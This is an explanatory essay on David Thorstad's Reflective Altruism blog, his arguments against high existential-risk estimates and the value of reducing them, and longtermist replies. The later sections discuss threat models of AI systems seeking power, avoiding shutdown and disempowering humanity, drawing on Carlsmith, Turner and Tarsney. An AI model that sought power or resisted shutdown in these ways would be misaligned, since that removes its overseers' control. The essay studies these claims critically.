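# Reflective Altruism: the influence of David Thorstad's blog and its place among critics of effective altruism

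## What is Reflective Altruism, and how close is its author to effective altruism?

Reflective Altruism is a blog about effective altruism by David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good per dollar or hour. Its main public discussion site is the EA Forum, where readers vote posts and comments up or down. The forum's *Community* page describes EA as partly a professional network of people who want careers with impact and partly a social community.

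Many effective altruists accept longtermism, the view that in a large class of decisions the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future. Longtermists usually prioritize reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. They discuss engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence most. Thorstad thinks that effective altruists overstate both the size of existential risk and the value of reducing it.

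### The blog

Thorstad started the blog in December 2022 under the name Ineffective Altruism, when he was a research fellow at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford University institute for academic research on how to do good most effectively. By May 2023 he had renamed it Reflective Altruism on the advice of readers, though the old web address remained in use until 2024. Thorstad (2023) explained in *Blog update* that the original name "hit much harder than I had intended", gave readers the wrong idea of how serious the content was, and overlapped with an earlier online discussion from which he wanted to keep his distance.

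Thorstad writes in series, each of which develops one subject over several posts. He first planned to publish two or three short posts a week, but readers told him they preferred longer pieces at a slower pace. By May 2023 he was posting weekly, often at 3,000 to 5,000 words, with an audio version. After he started his job at Vanderbilt, he moved to a post every two weeks. Thorstad (2024) explained in *Blog update* that he no longer felt sure he could keep up the quality on a weekly schedule.

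By then the blog had thirteen series. Several summarise his own academic papers. The longest, "Exaggerating the risks", examines the evidence behind published estimates of existential risk, one estimate at a time. By the end of 2024 it had seventeen parts, covering climate change, biological threats and a well-known report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Other series concern the movement more than its arguments, such as "Billionaire philanthropy", "Belonging" (on inclusion and sexual misconduct) and "Epistemics", the movement's word for the practices that shape what its members believe. A series begun in 2024 covers race science in and around EA.

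The blog stayed active after that. Part 20 of "Exaggerating the risks", on the forecasts behind the scenario *AI 2027*, appeared on the EA Forum on 1 January 2026. Later that year, with *Getting it right*, Thorstad (2026) reached the fourth part of a series on what effective altruists do well. Earlier parts covered their giving, their work in global health and their ambition. He also continued his academic work on the same themes. One common argument for AI risk needs a strong version of the claim that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power. In June, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argued that the leading defences of the argument do not establish this premise. He is also writing a book, *Beyond Longtermism*, which he described in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, as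 a web of challenges meant to push readers towards short- and medium-term alternatives.

### What he shares with the people he criticises

Most philosophical critics of longtermism reject some part of the moral theory underneath it. Thorstad accepts most of that theory. In his 2023 update Thorstad listed four views that he holds or is sympathetic to:

- Consequentialism: whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are.
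- Totalism: one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing, so that adding happy people makes the world better.
- Expected value maximisation: one should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest sum.
- Fanaticism: a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous good can be better than the certainty of a large but ordinary one.

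Together, these views seem to lead straight to longtermism. Suppose that 10 quadrillion people (10¹⁶) could live in the future if humanity survives. An action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save ten billion lives in expectation, more than the world's present population. Totalism counts those future lives in full, and fanaticism rules out dismissing a one-in-a-million chance as too small to matter. Thorstad says that when he came to Oxford in 2020, people widely thought these views led almost inevitably to longtermism. He set out to show that someone could hold them and still not be convinced of longtermism.

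He also rejects two common ways out: pure time preference, which gives wellbeing less weight merely because it comes later, and person-affecting views, on which it is no loss if merely possible people never exist. In December 2024, a Forum reader, Jonas Hallgren, suspected that Thorstad's arguments depended on such ideas. Thorstad replied that he does not rely on either "because I think they are false".

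So the dispute is mostly about what goes into the calculation: how likely the catastrophes are, how far anyone can reduce them, and how long the benefit lasts. Effective altruists therefore cannot dismiss these objections as a clash of values. A drawback of this approach is that much of the blog relies on a framework that readers who reject totalism or fanaticism do not accept.

Thorstad also disagrees with effective altruists about method. They circulate much of their research as forum posts and online reports, and he wants it to go through academic peer review. He told Hallgren that he would like to see the Forum posts of Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, turned into research papers. He added that academics tend to doubt work that appears online before it has appeared in a scholarly venue.

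### Career and money

Thorstad has extensive connections to the movement. According to his 2024 CV, he received his doctorate from Harvard in 2020 and worked at the Global Priorities Institute from July 2020 to August 2023. He then took up the post at Vanderbilt and remained affiliated with the institute. While in Oxford he helped to organise eight of the institute's workshops on global priorities research and chaired its diversity initiative. He has refereed more than once for Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder in EA. He has also spoken at the movement's regional EAGx conferences in Oxford, Singapore and Cambridge, and at an online one in 2024.

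Thorstad has also received EA funding. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, gave him and his co-recipients $40,000 in 2022 and £20,000 in 2023 for events, apparently the two student workshops for under-represented groups that they ran together. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund gave $24,460 for a summer diversity programme. None of these grants paid for criticism of EA, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker concerned with humanity's long-term survival, did fund some. It paid for "What power-seeking theorems do not show", a paper that argues against mathematical results meant to prove that a wide range of AI systems would seek power. In 2026 Thorstad wrote that the same fund was supporting his research.

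The blog has cost very little to run. In 2023 Thorstad asked Manifund, a website on which donors and grantmakers fund projects in public, for $1,000 to cover two years of web hosting, a Twitter subscription and text-to-speech software. He warned possible donors that if they thought near-term existential risk was very high, "I might be among the worst people ever born." Within twelve hours he had $2,000. Austin Chen of Manifund, who made the grant, said he disagreed with Thorstad on many things but thought it good to have someone keeping EA and longtermist causes honest. Chen then wrote that he might have been too hasty and would have cut the grant to $1,000 if there had been a convenient way to do it. The grant is evidence of goodwill, but it was a small risk for a grantmaker used to much larger sums.

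Thorstad's closest tie to effective altruism is perhaps *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), which he co-edited and which is the first peer-reviewed collection on the subject. Oxford University Press published it as an open-access volume with thirty chapters and an introduction. His co-editor Hilary Greaves, formerly his director at the Global Priorities Institute, is one of longtermism's main academic defenders. The EA Forum held an essay competition around the book, which drew 67 entries. In *‘Essays on Longtermism’ Competition Winners*, Tremlett (2025) thanked Thorstad as a judge alongside Greaves and William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism and the author of *What We Owe the Future*.

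Even so, when a reader asked in 2023 why he did not post everything to the Forum, Thorstad replied, "I'm not an effective altruist". He said he needed some distance, both in whom he was accountable to and in how others saw him. In the same update he described most of his readers as effective altruists, "often quite engaged ones". He is close enough to the movement to know its arguments well and to have its members listen to him. That closeness might also make a critic more lenient, but he has still written about his hosts' donors and about misconduct in their community.

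### The journals

Thorstad treats the blog as outreach and his papers as the real work. In 2024 he wrote that much of his academic writing is significantly better than his blogging. Well-regarded philosophy journals have published four of his papers on longtermism and existential risk.

| Paper | Journal | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, low reward | *Philosophy and Public Affairs* | High existential risk tends to lower the value of reducing it |
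| Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk | *Ethics* | Common calculations inflate that value through three errors |
| Against the singularity hypothesis | *Philosophical Studies* | The case for runaway growth in machine intelligence rests on weak assumptions |
| The scope of longtermism | *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* | Longtermism may hold for fewer decisions than its defenders suppose |

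The last of these was forthcoming when Stone announced it in *The scope of longtermism by David Thorstad* for the MINT Lab. Thorstad is affiliated with the lab, a research group at the Australian National University.

The venues matter because such journals publish only papers that expert referees have approved, and they reject most submissions. A Forum user called mhendric explained this to other readers in a comment on the 2024 update, calling *Ethics* the most highly regarded ethics journal in the discipline and comparing it to *Science* or *Nature*. Little of the literature Thorstad criticises has been through similarly selective review.

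Acceptance by a journal shows that specialists found an argument competent and new, but not that it is right. Thorstad reports on his Forum profile that almost all of his academic readers have less confidence than he does in many of the claims he attacks, and that journals most often reject his papers on EA because they consider those claims too weak to deserve an answer. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected the paper on power-seeking theorems, worrying that a critical takedown "could lend legitimacy" to its targets. Since these readers already doubt the claims he criticises, their approval is good evidence of rigour but weaker evidence that he has answered the best case a longtermist could make.

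### Prizes and praise

Thorstad won his one formal award from the movement before he started the blog. It came from a contest the EA Forum ran in 2022 for criticism of EA, including "red teaming", which means attacking one's own side's plans to find their faults. *Announcing a contest* (2022) set a deadline of 1 September and opened the contest to people outside the movement. The organisers received 341 submissions and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them.

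Thorstad entered the contest with a Forum version of his working paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), published under the same title in March of that year. It won an honourable mention worth $1,000, below the second prizes of $5,000 and the top prizes of $20,000 or $25,000. The judges liked that he had built a concrete model of the value of the future and had shown what one would have to believe to reach certain conclusions. They disliked his lack of engagement with the actual reasons for finding the assumptions plausible or implausible. They thought the top comment under the post supplied those counterpoints so well that they also paid its writer $1,000, although nobody had entered the comment in the contest.

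That honour was modest and came with a rebuttal. Some honourable mentions had scores from only two panel members, and the judges asked readers not to take the awards in that category as strong endorsements. Thorstad does not list the prize on his CV.

There is no record of a later one. The awards on his 2024 CV are academic and teaching honours, the most recent from 2020. Open Philanthropy held another large contest in 2023, for essays that might change its views on AI. It received 135 submissions (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*), but there is no sign that Thorstad won anything in it.

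The informal signs are more plentiful but individually weak. Thorstad's Forum post announcing the blog scored about 125 points, and his updates in May 2023 and December 2024 scored 165 and 98. These are good scores for the site, but they do not show how many people voted, because established users' votes carry more weight. An upvote may also mean only that the voter is glad someone is writing careful criticism. Thorstad has counted at least 115 Forum posts that discuss his work, but some of them critically evaluate his arguments, so the count measures attention rather than agreement.

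Some readers have praised the blog. In December 2024, mhendric called it the most reliable source of high-quality criticism of EA they had found, and the comment received 42 points. The same user had praised the blog in similar terms nineteen months earlier, so the two comments reflect one reader's view.

He has also been invited onto podcasts, including *The Gradient*, *Critiques of EA* and *Bio(un)ethical*. His *Bio(un)ethical* episode, *#18 David Thorstad*, is a long interview on evidence and uncertainty. He had twice advised one of the podcast's two hosts, Leah Pierson, in a programme for young researchers at the Global Priorities Institute, so that invitation is weak evidence of his reach beyond people who already knew him.

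Someone using the name "Unofficial Reflective Altruism Cross-Poster" has been copying Thorstad's posts to the EA Forum, which he said in 2023 he would welcome others doing. The response has been lukewarm. A post from the "Epistemics" series had 26 points and 24 comments in the Forum's listings for late December 2025, and the piece on *AI 2027* a week later had 14 points and 6 comments. Forum users also downvoted a link to Thorstad's post on the blogger Scott Alexander, part of his series on race science, when another user, Gaensbauer, shared it.

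## How have longtermists answered his case against the astronomical value of reducing existential risk?

Thorstad's best-known argument concerns two claims that many longtermists accept. Existential risk pessimism is the claim that existential risk is now very high, for example 10–20% this century. The astronomical value thesis is the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomically high value. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that pessimism counts against the thesis unless one adds a strong assumption about how safe the future will become. This is surprising because large dangers usually deserve more attention than small ones.

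### The simple model

Thorstad begins with a model from Toby Ord. In this model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction.

If humanity survives the present century, it can expect to enjoy 1/r centuries in total, counting this one, so survival is worth v/r. Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of survival rises by f·r, and the expected gain is

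f·r × v/r = f·v.

The gain from cutting this century's risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. If the risk is 20% and is cut by a tenth, to 18%, the chance of survival rises by two percentage points. Survival is worth 5v, where v is the value of a century of human life, so the gain is 0.1v. If the risk were only 2%, the same proportional cut would add a tenth as much to the chance of survival, but survival would be worth ten times as much, so the gain would again be 0.1v. Even removing this century's risk entirely would gain no more than v, which is a great deal but far less than the values longtermists usually cite.

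Thorstad tries several changes that might rescue the astronomical value thesis. Measuring risk reduction in percentage points makes matters worse for pessimists, because a cut of 0.1 points is worth a hundred times more when risk is 0.2% than when it is 20%. If people today could cut risk by a tenth in every future century at once, that would still be worth only five ninths of v at 20% risk. Assuming that later centuries become more valuable helps more, but mostly for optimists. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v at 20% risk and 49,950v at 0.2%.

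### The time of perils

The change that works best for a pessimist is to adopt the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and then drops.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
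|---|---|---|---|
| This century only | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

These numbers illustrate how the model behaves and are not estimates. In the top right corner, humanity can expect about 10,000 safe centuries if it survives this one, and raising its chance of survival by two points is worth about 200v. That is 2,000 times the result under constant risk, and the time of perils accounts for the whole difference. If the danger lasts for twenty centuries, humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving them all, so getting it through the first achieves much less.

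The top row also shows a limit to Thorstad's claim that pessimism lowers the value of reducing risk. If the danger ends with this century, doubling the current risk to 40% doubles the value of the same proportional cut, to 400v. His claim therefore doesn't apply to a pessimist who is confident of safety after 2100. But that confidence needs justifying, especially by people who think risk is high because technology is advancing, since technology will presumably keep advancing.

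Thorstad finds the arguments he examines inconclusive. Ord, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already hold at least 5% of the world's people. If such a country merged into a world government, its leaders would care about at most twenty times as many people, a far smaller change than the drop in risk that pessimists need. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies get richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments available, but he objects that Aschenbrenner's model makes consumption the source of risk, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology, and that it assumes societies spend their resources optimally.

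Others hope that settling space will protect humanity. It would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from an engineered pandemic or a hostile superintelligence. He leaves aside the idea that advanced AI could end the time of perils by managing every other risk, saying that it raises questions too difficult to treat in one paper.

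### Three alleged mistakes

In a companion paper, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists, in their published calculations, confuse cumulative risk with risk over a shorter period and ignore background risk and population dynamics. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* is the working paper for his article in *Ethics*.

His example of the first mistake comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. The arithmetic is correct if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. But for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving that long, the average risk per century must be only one or two in a million, about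 five orders of magnitude below what many longtermists think it is now. Such a small reduction in cumulative risk would therefore require almost perfect safety for ten million centuries, nearly all of them beyond the control of anyone alive.

Background risk is the existential risk that remains, now and later, after one particular threat has been reduced. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years. One of their models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad assumes a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, it rises further, to between $35,000 and $100,000. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.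 These results depend heavily on pessimism about existential risk. With a total risk of 1% per century and a lasting reduction in biological risk, the cost returns to $18 to $50.

The last alleged mistake is to assume that humanity will fill whatever space it has. William MacAskill pictures 50 quadrillion (5 × 10¹⁶) people still to come if humanity stays on Earth for 500 million years. But birth rates tend to fall as countries grow richer, and in most developed countries they have for decades been too low to sustain the population. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Thorstad accepts that such long projections could be wrong, and that digital minds, if they are possible and people design them to multiply, might come much closer to filling the available space.

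### Could safety last?

In May 2025, Mathers asked EA Forum users for a good answer to these papers (*Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed him to an answer by Carl Shulman, a longtermist researcher who thinks lasting safety is plausible if civilisation survives the next few centuries. Shulman's answer does not require lasting safety to be certain. In the worked example, a 50% credence that risk drops to 0.01% after this century still gives about 100v.

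Uncertainty about the level of risk generally helps the longtermist case. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the constant risk is 1% or 0.1% per century. Humanity's expected future is then 100 or 1,000 centuries, which averages 550. Using the average risk of 0.55% would give only about 180, because it understates how much the safer possibility adds to the expected length of the future. A longer critique, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, applies this reasoning to the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks is at least ten times too high. Someone who found the two equally credible should use a figure much closer to Ng's.

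Greenblatt made a similar reply about population. He wrote that many people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and that no group is clearly opposed. He also thought that low fertility could not last, because families who have more children will make up a growing share of the population. Thorstad had already discussed the fertility argument in his paper, writing that birth rates are falling quickly even in the most fertile groups and that children do not reliably inherit their parents' views on family size.

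A commenter on Thorstad's 2022 Forum post argued that people do not want to die and will put more resources into survival as they become richer. Thorstad replied that, in most models, humanity has a real chance of surviving indefinitely only if risk falls quickly and at least exponentially. He asked the commenter to write down a model that showed why it would.

He has been less willing to discuss the mechanism that many longtermists have in mind, which is that AI will make humanity safe. On the podcast *Bio(un)ethical*, he said the longest written version of this argument he could find was one or two paragraphs in a forum comment by a well-known effective altruist, whom he did not name. He answers arguments that people have developed in papers or books, and he thought this one gave him too little to engage with. That is a reasonable way to choose topics, but the lack of a journal article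 does not make an idea improbable. Thorstad's papers contain little that would change the mind of a reader who already accepts the argument.

### Asteroids

Philip Trammell, an economist who knows Thorstad well, thinks longtermists had refuted every important argument in Thorstad's papers before he wrote them. Trammell's main example is "The scope of longtermism", in which Thorstad argues that longtermism holds for relatively few decisions. According to Thorstad, the effects of most actions fade quickly, or their good and bad long-term effects are so hard to predict that they cancel out in expectation. In other cases, some action would have a large long-term benefit, but nobody knows which one.

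Trammell replied in Mathers's thread with an argument that Hilary Greaves and MacAskill had already made. Donors can give to groups that help track dangerous asteroids. Even on fairly low estimates of the value of the future, this does more than twice as much good in the long term as the best charity recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, does in the short term. So whenever someone decides where to give a dollar, the best option does most of its good in the long term. None of Thorstad's reasons for doubt applies, because astronomers can predict the paths of asteroids.

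Thorstad had already granted that longtermism held when the US Congress funded an asteroid survey, but he regarded this as a special case. When another Forum user, titotal, quoted that answer, Trammell called it a non-sequitur, since a donor can choose asteroid monitoring every time. Trammell seems right on this narrow point. Both papers define longtermism as a claim about how many decisions have a best option of this kind, so one good option that is always available is enough for the claim to cover every decision about donations.

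His point is a much weaker defense of what longtermists actually do. Karthik Tadepalli objected in the same thread that most longtermists do not put asteroids first, and Trammell answered that he was defending neither work on AI risk nor longtermism itself. A user called David T then observed that protecting humanity from asteroids is worth much less if AI may well destroy it soon, which is Thorstad's point about background risk. Trammell accepted this as a perfectly reasonable objection to Greaves and MacAskill, but said Thorstad had not made it in "The scope of longtermism".

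### Tarsney's model

The philosopher Christian Tarsney offered a more cautious defence before the blog began, in "The epistemic challenge to longtermism". He compared two ways of spending a million dollars. The first produces 10,000 years of healthy life for certain. The second slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, after which it settles the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The second has the higher expected value as long as the later risk of extinction is below about 1.34% per century.

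Thorstad kept the rest of the model but slowed the expansion. He assumed that each colony would need a thousand years to grow before its people had reason to move on, and that the next star would be five light years away. With these changes, the longtermist option is better only if the risk is below about 0.145% per century. At Tarsney's original threshold, the near-term option is five hundred times better.

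In the passage that Leonard Dung quoted to Mathers, Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for anyone who simply maximises expected value and does not mind relying on "minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs". For everyone else, he says, it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but not obvious. Thorstad cannot easily dismiss the case merely because the probabilities are tiny, since he said on *Bio(un)ethical* that he has some worries about fanaticism but knows of no non-fanatical decision theory that he likes. He therefore has to show that the probabilities or the payoffs are smaller than longtermists suppose.

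### Is a 1% chance enough?

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell thinks Thorstad has not shown this. Thorstad had called the arguments for the time of perils "inconclusive", and Chappell replied that they do not need to be conclusive. He argued that if one credible model implies extremely high stakes, a 1% credence in it is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, whatever the other models imply. The worked example supports his argument, since a 1% credence in the 200v case contributes 2v, twenty times the 0.1v that the constant-risk model gives.

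Bentham's Bulldog (2025) made the same argument with larger numbers in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. The blogger supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that humanity would get that far after escaping one catastrophe. Together these assumptions make reducing risk a hundred times less valuable. But Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people. If that figure has even a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number is 10⁴⁸, and dividing it by a hundred hardly matters. The blogger answers the objection about declining fertility in the same way, since a 1% chance that people will fill the available space divides the expected number by only another hundred.

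Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, posted on 26 December 2025. He calls this way of arguing the nontrivial probability gambit, by which he means defending a doubtful claim by giving it a small but non-negligible probability without new evidence. His first objection is that anyone can invent high-stakes possibilities. His example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Since countless detailed stories about the future exclude one another, most of them must have very low probabilities.

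The time of perils hypothesis also combines several claims. Risk must be very high now, fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stay low for a million years or more without exception. Thorstad sees no reason to start with a probability near 1% that all of these claims are true.

### Shedding zeroes

His other objection is that the losses add up when longtermists repeat the gambit. Shedding zeroes is Thorstad's strategy of combining several objections, each of which removes orders of magnitude from the estimated value of longtermist projects, and it is the plan of his book manuscript, *Beyond Longtermism*. On *Bio(un)ethical* he said that whenever he gives a paper, someone tells him that longtermism can withstand that paper's objection, but he wants to know whether it can withstand all of them together.

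In the worked example, a 1% credence in the time of perils reduces 200v to 2v. If the value of those later centuries also depends on the population not collapsing, and that also gets a 1% credence, the contribution falls to 0.02v, which is less than the constant-risk model gives. A third factor of 1%, perhaps for doubts about acting on tiny probabilities, reduces it to 0.0002v.

Defenders of longtermism can reply that 200v is far too low a starting point. The commenter under Thorstad's 2022 post who wrote about resources and survival also guessed that later centuries could be at least a billion times as valuable as this one, based on the share of the sun's energy that people now use. In that case it would take six discounts, each leaving 1% of the value, to bring the figure down to 0.2v, and Bentham's Bulldog starts from far higher numbers. Thorstad accepts that the outcome depends on the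 numbers. He thinks longtermists can perhaps make the gambit once, but probably not a dozen times.

Multiplying the discounts like this also assumes that the claims are independent. But the same advanced AI might both make humanity safe and create enormous digital populations. Someone who gives that a 1% chance should divide the estimate by 100 once to account for both doubts, not once for each. Thorstad's strategy will therefore be most convincing where his objections are largely unrelated.

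Repeated discounts weaken the longtermist case more for people who doubt fanaticism, since they may ignore very small probabilities. The philosopher Bradley Monton has proposed ignoring those below 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Greaves and MacAskill suggest at least a one in 100,000 chance that a billion dollars of careful spending would prevent an AI catastrophe, which is far above that threshold. But if the astronomical payoff also depended on six independent claims, each with a 1% probability, a one in 100,000 chance would fall to 10⁻¹⁷, which Monton would ignore.

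### Whose priors?

Someone on either side can accept that the gain under constant risk is f·v, that a 1% credence in 200v contributes 2v, and that independent discounts multiply, so most of the dispute isn't mathematical. Chappell is right that "inconclusive" arguments are not enough to rule out high stakes, and Thorstad is right that small credences add up to large discounts. Trammell's objection depends on what longtermism means. The remaining disagreement is about priors, the probabilities to assign to lasting safety and a vast population before looking for evidence. Thorstad agrees. He said on *Bio(un)ethical* that "all of the disagreement is about priors", and that his conversations with effective altruists usually reach this point within an hour. He finds the claims crazy, they find them plausible, and neither side has further reasons to give.

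Chappell replied to the December post on the Forum three days later. He thinks Thorstad treats his own priors as the default and demands extensive argument only from people who do not share them, which is "just stacking the deck". Chappell finds Shulman's case for lasting stability reasonably plausible and Thorstad's confidence implausible, for instance in apparently assuming that people could not settle other stars within two thousand years. He says that anyone who wants to change another person's mind has to offer an argument that person can accept. Chappell also complained that Thorstad had misread his 1% figure, which he had used to show how expected value works without trying to prove it was right.

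Chappell has a point about the burden of proof, but it applies to both sides. A longtermist who wants to move money from malaria to existential risk is also asking other people to accept a prior.

Some Forum users did argue about the priors directly in 2022. One pointed out under Thorstad's post that humanity's long survival shows that risk was low in the past. If risk is high now, it must either stay high or fall again, and this user saw no reason to think a fall much less likely than permanent danger. Another replied that risk might rise and fall repeatedly, or change in rare, sudden jumps, and that many such patterns would keep it high for a long time. The first user admitted overlooking the possibility of repeated rises and falls, and conceded that priors alone might justify a probability of between 90% and 99.9% that there will be no time of perils. At 90%, the 200v case still contributes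 20v, but at 99.9% it contributes 0.2v, hardly more than the constant-risk model gives without it.

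## Has the blog changed estimates of existential risk or the priorities built on them?

Some readers say that Thorstad changed their minds, but there is no known case of a published risk estimate or a major funding decision changing because of him. His criticism of work on existential risk could change how probable people think a catastrophe is, how valuable they think it would be to prevent one, or where they put their money and careers, and any of these can change without the others. Someone who halves their estimate of AI risk may still think it is the world's most important problem, and a funder may move its money for reasons unrelated to the probability of a catastrophe or the value of preventing one.

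### Climate change and pandemics

Thorstad argues for lower estimates of existential risk mainly in his series "Exaggerating the risks". He began it with climate change, using as his case study Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* that climate change has about a one in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century. Thorstad thinks climate change will do great harm but is very unlikely to kill everyone. On the Into AI Safety podcast in October 2025, he criticised both people who call it an existential risk and people who conclude that nobody needs to work on it because it isn't one.

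Even if Thorstad's arguments about climate change succeeded completely, they would lower Ord's estimate of total existential risk, which is one in six, by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Engineered pandemics matter more, because Ord puts their risk at one in 30. Thorstad spent nine parts of the series on biological risk. He gave general reasons for doubt, answered arguments by Ord and William MacAskill, and examined claims that large language models add to the danger.

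Thorstad wrote that "most experts are deeply skeptical of Ord's claim", and one of the most upvoted comments on the EA Forum criticized him for it. He considered the statement uncontroversial and asked another commenter to support him publicly. If he is right, the series introduced effective altruists to doubts that most experts already had, and did not need to change the experts' minds.

### Carlsmith and power-seeking

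Parts 6 to 8 deal with Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He expects agents that share human aims to be much harder to build than agents that merely look attractive to deploy. He then argues that some misaligned agents will seek power over people, that this will grow until humanity has completely lost control, and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe. He gives each step a probability, given the earlier ones, and multiplies them to get about 5%. A critic who halves any one of these probabilities also halves the total.

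Carlsmith revised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022, before the blog existed. He restated the argument in 2025 in *Essays on Longtermism*, which Thorstad co-edited.

The posts also led to academic work. Thorstad's June 2026 paper builds on a distinction he drew in Part 8 between what would help an agent achieve its goals and what the agent will actually pursue. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's argument needs a much stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power, or something like it, so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

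One defence of this claim starts from cases where training goes wrong. For example, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to seek the keys themselves, and in places with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such failures happen but thinks they are far too mild to support the argument, and that many depend on very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o was, as he says, far from the best model available, and a good answer in conversation does not show how an agent would behave during a long task in which harming people was useful.

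Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed that agents usually do better by keeping their options open. For example, suppose an agent can end up in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, and it prefers one state to the others. If every way of assigning its values to the states counts equally, shutdown is the preferred state in only a third of them. With ten states, it is preferred in a tenth.

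Thorstad makes three objections:

- The theorems concern agents that avoid shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at everyone else's expense. "Power" in their model means the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent whose goal is to save the whales would want that too.
- Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most agents would now choose to go there and count sheep. If they would, the danger is easy to fix. If they would see that all these states are much alike, then counting states says little about behaviour.
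- Shuffled values do not show what values training is likely to produce. Someone who could help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. The longer list of crimes means that more of the possible shuffles favour a crime, but it does not make this person any more likely to commit one.

The last objection seems the most damaging, because it shows that the theorems need a further assumption about how agents acquire their values. People who worry about AI can still argue directly that present training methods produce dangerous values.

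In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney acknowledges that Thorstad and another critic, Dmitri Gallow, had exposed the lack of a satisfactory general formal version of the claim that they would. Tarsney tries to supply one. He imagines an agent about whose final goals nothing is known, so that any outcome is as likely as any other to be its favourite, and asks whether it would usually choose more power. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim. But often nobody can tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants, so the claim may predict little. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which are the ones people fear most. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe. His paper is the clearest sign that Thorstad's criticism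 has prompted new research on AI risk, but it partly restores the claim Thorstad attacked and does not estimate the risk.

### AI 2027

Later parts of the series discuss *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Part 20 examines one of the methods behind its timeline, which forecasts when models will master a set of research tasks and then adds time for the gaps between those tasks and real work. On the podcast, Thorstad called its writers serious people who could have done better. He thought they had packaged the scenario to spread quickly, and that on a close look the arguments "really weren't there".

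Another critic, the Forum user titotal, had more visible success with the same forecast. After titotal found several mistakes in the model, its authors paid him a $500 bounty and said they would fix most of them. They stood by their main conclusions, but one of them later thought the changes might move their median date significantly. They had already published a new version of the model by the time Part 20 reached the Forum on 1 January 2026. There is no similar sign that they changed anything in response to Thorstad.

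### Will AI progress keep accelerating?

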